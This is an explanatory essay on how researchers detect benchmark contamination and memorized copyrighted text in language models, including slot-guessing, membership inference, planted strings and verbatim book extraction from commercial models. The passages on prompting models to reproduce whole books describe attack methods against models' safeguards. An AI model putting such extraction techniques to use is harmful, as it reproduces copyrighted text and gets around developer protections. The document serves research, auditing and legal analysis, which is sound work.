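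OpenAI checked 1,000 randomly chosen ARC questions and estimated that about 3.4% of them were in GPT-4's pretraining data. If that is right, and the hidden words are spread evenly over the questions, fewer than two of the 51 filtered words came from contaminated questions. At least five of GPT-4's seven correct answers would then need another explanation, most likely guessing. The estimate could be too low because the search missed altered copies, or too high because matching fragments of a question can produce false matches.

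If GPT-4 had memorized ARC-Challenge as thoroughly as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 memorized GPQA, it should have recovered about 43 of the 51 filtered words, but it recovered seven. On CommonsenseQA, it recovered one of 86. The study therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-4 memorized either benchmark wholesale, though it could have been trained on both and retained little of the wording. Recovering a word from a question also wouldn't show that the model had seen the answer, which is what would unfairly raise its score.

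### Newer models and a contaminated coding benchmark

Researchers still use slot guessing on current models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applied the version that hides wrong answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models correctly guessed far more of the hidden answers in existing benchmarks than in newly generated ones, which could indicate contamination. But they also guessed some correctly in the new questions, probably because answer options follow patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written those questions and Claude Opus 4.6 had checked them, so their style was somewhat familiar to both models.

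The best-documented recent case involves much longer text and comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It found that some of the tests were faulty and that all the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of the tasks or their solutions.

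OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their descriptions left out details that the tests required. One test needed a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

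The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task description and the official fix, and 15 turns to get details from each model. Another model judged how much the answers revealed. Where contamination looked strong, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

The printed examples vary in strength:

- **GPT-5.2** wrote essentially the official fix for a login problem after seeing part of the description. A good programmer could have guessed most of it from that hint, though the official fix also checked for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.
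- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a 13-word comment from the code word for word. Even if it had an even chance of guessing each word, it would get all 13 right only once in about 8,000 attempts.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's ID number, yet it described the problem (usernames that end in a line break) and gave the corrected code. Nothing about the number suggests usernames.

The last two are much stronger evidence of memorization than any single hidden word. GPT-4 seems to guess about one in 15 of the words to which BERT assigns almost no probability, so one correct word is weak evidence. But these examples don't show that the models trained on the benchmark itself. The comment that Claude quoted was in the project's public code until the fix removed it, and the ID contains the number of the fix's page on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. This hardly matters for the score,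 since a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage wherever it saw the fix.

Unlike this kind of questioning, the surprisal probe produces a rate, so a tester can run the same procedure on seen and unseen texts and compare the results. OpenAI chose its examples for their strength, so they don't show how common such recall is or how often 15 turns of prompting would produce a convincing answer by luck.

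In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which human experts gradually revealed each SWE-bench Verified task to a model and checked whether it produced details they hadn't given it. Every model they tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled specific code changes or test details on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more persuasive because the 65% figure also counts cases where a model named an affected file, which a programmer who knows the project could often do from the description.

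Chen and colleagues also measured how familiarity affects the score, which hidden-word tests can't do. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The name "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The share of tasks that models solved on the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguises didn't lower the score on tasks newer than the models, so the disguises alone probably don't make tasks much harder. Still, Chen and colleagues can't attribute the whole drop to memorized fixes, because some of it may come from general familiarity with popular projects.

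## What a correct guess proves, and what disclosure would add

### Three claims

A novelist would need different evidence to show that GPT-4 has information about her book, that it has memorized a passage, and that OpenAI trained it on a particular copy.

A model can learn a book's plot and characters just from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got GPT-4.1 to retell part of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events, but none of the text matched the novel closely enough, for long enough, to count as extraction.

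Correct guesses of words like "loam" support the claim that the model memorized a passage, meaning that it stored the wording, while correct guesses of hidden names mostly support the weaker claim that it knows the book.

If GPT-4 memorized a passage, that wording was somewhere in its training data, but the surprisal probe can't show which source it came from. The text could have come from an e-book that OpenAI bought, a pirate library or a long quotation on a fan site. The source can matter in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A probe could tell two copies apart only if their wording differed, for example because one had a distinctive misprint.

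### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference can't prove that a developer trained a model on a given text. Such a proof needs a low false positive rate, which they define strictly. If OpenAI had collected its training data, including the novel, and then tossed a coin to decide whether to remove the novel before training, the false positive rate would be the chance that the test still identified the novel as training data after it had been removed. To measure that rate, someone would have to train GPT-4 again without the novel, probably many times. Outsiders don't have the data, and even if they did, the retraining would be prohibitively expensive.

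Testers use other unseen texts instead, as Ravichander and colleagues did with books from 2023. That measures how often the test wrongly flags unseen books in general, but the novelist needs the rate for her own book. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a toy example in which a test wrongly flags one particular text half the time and never flags any other, so its false positive rate measured on the other texts is zero. An unusually predictable novel could cause the same problem in practice.

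The suggested comparison of Times articles from just before and just after the end of GPT-4's training data is fairer, but it works only for articles published near that date. If OpenAI copied the Times website in 2022, no article from early 2023 would be in the data, even though thousands of older ones might be. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of its training data is newer than the official cutoff, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the articles treated as unseen. Recent articles have also had little time to spread across the web, which makes a model less likely to memorize them.

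Zhang, Das and colleagues show that comparing the published wording with an author's unpublished drafts, which nobody else has seen, also fails as a control. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because the web is full of pages about him. A fair test would need a world in which Rowling had published the name "Leo Osborne" and people had written about him instead.

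This is a serious problem for hidden names. It matters much less for "hexagon" in a throwaway insult, because reviewers are unlikely to discuss the line, though somebody may have quoted it.

The argument seems right about proof, but not every decision requires proof. A rough error rate is very useful to a researcher deciding whether to distrust a benchmark score, though a court should want stronger evidence before awarding damages.

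### Evidence that meets the bar

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on a text. One is a random string that the publisher plants in the text. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page and later rank all the possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never saw the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so with N possible numbers, its chance of landing in the top k is at most k/N. Treating a rank in the top 1% as evidence of training therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 1%, and the test requires no retraining.

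Watermarks use a similar idea. A secret random key slightly biases the choice of words throughout a text, and the tester checks the model's output for the same bias. The usual method applies the bias while a language model is writing, so it suits machine-written text better than a finished novel.

The remaining kind is long verbatim extraction. If a short prompt gets a model to produce a long, distinctive passage, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, and the formula assumes they are about equally likely. But when the passage is several sentences of ordinary prose, there are so many plausible continuations that precision hardly matters.

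The surprisal probe falls between membership inference and extraction. Like extraction, it requires the model to produce the exact words of the text, but only one word at a time and with the rest of the passage supplied, which leaves few plausible answers.

A stricter rule would move the probe closer to extraction. If GPT-4 guesses each hidden word correctly about 6.5% of the time, as estimated earlier, it would get at least six out of ten right in only about one in 80,000 passages. The real rate would be higher, because a model that guesses one word in a passage well probably guesses the others well too. A stricter rule would also miss more memorized passages. Ravichander and colleagues report results only for the two-word rule, so readers can't measure either effect from their figures.

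Two other controls would help:

- **An older model.** A tester could give the same gaps to a strong model whose training ended before the book came out. Any word it gets right is guessable. This keeps the text fixed, which comparisons between books can't do, but it is useless for *1984*, which is older than every language model.
- **A planted detail.** Before publication, a novelist could list 1,000 equally suitable names for a racehorse that appears once, and pick one at random. A model that was never exposed to her choice has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of naming the right horse on its first try. With two such details, the chance of getting both is one in a million. This would turn the surprisal probe into a version of the planted-string test, at almost no cost to the book. It can't help with books already in print, and a reviewer who mentioned the horse would spoil it.

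### Accusing many texts at once

A publisher with thousands of titles may care less about any single book than about the share of its accusations that are false. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, offer a way to limit that share. They score each suspect text and compare the score with those of texts the model is known not to have seen. If four of 99 unseen texts look at least as suspicious as the suspect, the suspect gets a p-value of (1 + 4)/(99 + 1), or 5%. A standard statistical procedure then sets a cutoff that keeps the expected share of false accusations below a chosen limit.

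The earlier example of 1,000 passages, of which GPT-4 had trained on 100, shows why this is useful. The surprisal probe flagged about 184 of them. But if 13.5% of unseen passages pass the two-word rule, we would expect about 135 flags even if GPT-4 had seen none of the 1,000, so up to 73% of the flags could be false. To keep that share to 10% or less, an auditor would have to require more recovered words or make no accusations at all.

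Under this guarantee, the method misses many training texts. In one set of tests on Wikipedia texts, it found only 1.7% to 5.9% of them with a 10% limit on false accusations, depending on how it scored the texts, and 29% to 53% with a 30% limit. The guarantee also assumes that the known unseen texts resemble the unseen texts under suspicion. Liu and colleagues suggest using material from after the training cutoff as the known unseen texts, which brings back the problem of comparing old texts with new ones.

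Developers could also make detection harder by paraphrasing texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) tests this. Across five kinds of text, eight detection methods had an average score of 0.95 when the model trained on the originals. With the more damaging of two kinds of paraphrase, the average fell to between 0.02 and 0.15. The surprisal probe would presumably do worse too, since a paraphrase might replace "loam" with "soil". This doesn't weaken a positive result, but it is a reason not to treat a negative result as proof that the developer didn't use the text.

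### What more access buys

For open-weight models, testers can read the target model's probabilities directly. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues developed, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage. The reasoning is close to that of the surprisal probe, in that training on a passage should raise the probability a model assigns to even the passage's most unusual words.

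Ravichander and colleagues tested Min-K% on Llama-2-70B with the BookMIA passages. It reached 99.5% precision at 10.0% recall using the least likely 5% of tokens. The surprisal probe with hidden names had 75.8% precision at 29.6% recall.

The low recall of Min-K% probably results from where its threshold was set. The published figures imply that it flagged about 400 of the 8,000 passages, and 400 flags could cover at most 10% of the passages from older books. Almost all of the flags were correct. It is fairer to compare Min-K% with the surprisal probe using low-probability words, which had a similar recall of 8.5% but a precision of only 64.9%. The authors themselves recommend methods that use token probabilities whenever a model provides them.

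Both results come from BookMIA, and a simple word-count classifier can tell its old books from its new ones. This may inflate the Min-K% result more than the other, because older prose could raise the Min-K% score without the model producing any correct words.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, avoided the date problem by splitting each of four datasets at random. They fine-tuned small models on one half and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning, using the tokens that were hardest to predict. On one set of clinical notes, with a false positive rate of 1%, the method detected 43% of the training texts in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On another set it detected 8%. Hard words evidently can help detect training data even when the seen and unseen texts come from the same dataset. But these were small, freshly fine-tuned models with fully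 accessible probabilities, so the result is little evidence of how well the surprisal probe works on GPT-4.

For closed models, a tester can estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) do this in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, with a method they call WPMIA. They give the model the start of a text, ask for the next word ten times, and count how often the right word comes back, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They do this for every word in the text. They then repeat the process twice with seven texts placed in front, first texts that the model has probably seen and then texts that it hasn't, because the added texts affect familiar and unfamiliar passages differently.

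| Model | AUC | Seen texts detected at a 5% false positive rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.663 | 22.1% | $241 |

These figures look strong for GPT-5-Chat, but the benchmark, WikiMIA-25, also separates seen from unseen texts by date. Yi and Li (2026) built it from Wikipedia texts in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. The "seen" texts describe events added in 2015 and 2016, and the "unseen" texts describe events added between March and September 2025. As with the Times and CNN articles, the model has probably read far more about the earlier events. The test is also small, with 120 texts in each group before the researchers set some aside.

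WPMIA took about 240,000 requests per model, or roughly 1,000 for each 32-word text, while the surprisal probe needs at most ten for a 512-word passage. WPMIA also requires knowing some texts that the model was trained on and some that it wasn't. In a test on an open model, mislabelling six of the 14 added texts reduced its performance to chance.

### Whole books from commercial models

Extraction is far more convincing when it works. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave several commercial models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue it exactly, and then kept asking for more. The plain request worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini at a cost of $2.44, and 70.3% from Grok for $8.16.

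The conservative scoring counted only near-verbatim stretches with at least 100 matching words. Gemini's longest ran to 9,070 words, which luck can't explain. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all the models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the opening.

But Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily, tuned the settings for each model, and generally reported the best run. Even so, most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. The researchers claim memorization only for the passages they extracted. The surprisal probe is most useful where a model has memorized scattered words of a text that it refuses or is unable to reproduce.

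### Repeating the GPT-4 results

Ravichander and colleagues released their code and data, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Llama-2-70B experiments. The GPT-4 results, however, come from one version, gpt-4-0613, and can be repeated only while OpenAI offers it. The researchers warn that closed systems vary and that companies could train future models in ways that defeat the probe.

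Newer models can't simply replace the old one in these tests, because each generation needs new controls. Yi and Li describe how developers retire old models and release new ones whose training data includes the benchmark's "unseen" texts. When Yi and Li ran their tests, the oldest Gemini model available had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, three months after the end of the previous Wikipedia benchmark. Similarly, the 2023 books in BookMIA can't serve as unseen text for a model trained in 2025.

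### What courts and disclosure rules reveal

AI companies argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use and that they can't build competitive models without it. Rights-holders reply that a model has copied any work it reproduces. Ahmed and colleagues report that the judges in the first two US rulings on the question accepted that training can be fair use, within limits. Both judges also noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A surprisal probe wouldn't have shown this, because a handful of recovered words is not a substantial part of a book, though recovering pages of *Harry Potter* might.

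In Germany, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court disagreed and found that both the lyrics in the output and the memorized text inside the model could be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If it stands, evidence of memorization will matter in its own right, so the surprisal probe will be more relevant in Germany than in the US cases.

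A more direct method is to search the training data itself. In *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, which Ahmed and colleagues still listed among the open disputes over memorization, the newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI had provided machines on which they could do this. Such a search can establish that an article was in the data, and possibly which copy, without guessing at error rates. But few authors can afford a lawsuit to get that access.

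Ravichander and colleagues want developers to be more open about their data. They point to earlier work on documenting datasets and on tools that let anyone search a training corpus. A searchable index would settle most questions about whether a developer used a book or benchmark, though a search could miss altered copies. The index wouldn't show what the model had memorized, so the surprisal probe would still be needed. But it would make the probe much easier to validate, because testers could confidently pick texts the model had and hadn't seen.

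Current disclosure laws require much less than that:

- **The European Union's AI Act** makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template asks them to name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual works. An author could learn that her book was probably used if the summary named a dataset whose contents are public, such as Books3, a collection of pirated books. A newspaper might find its domain on the list, without learning which articles the developer took. A benchmark that sits in a few small files on GitHub would almost certainly stay invisible.
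- **California's AB 2013**, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. It has to cover the sources or owners of the data, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. A developer can answer all of this without naming a single book. The summary would expose a contaminated benchmark only if the developer chose to list that benchmark as a dataset.
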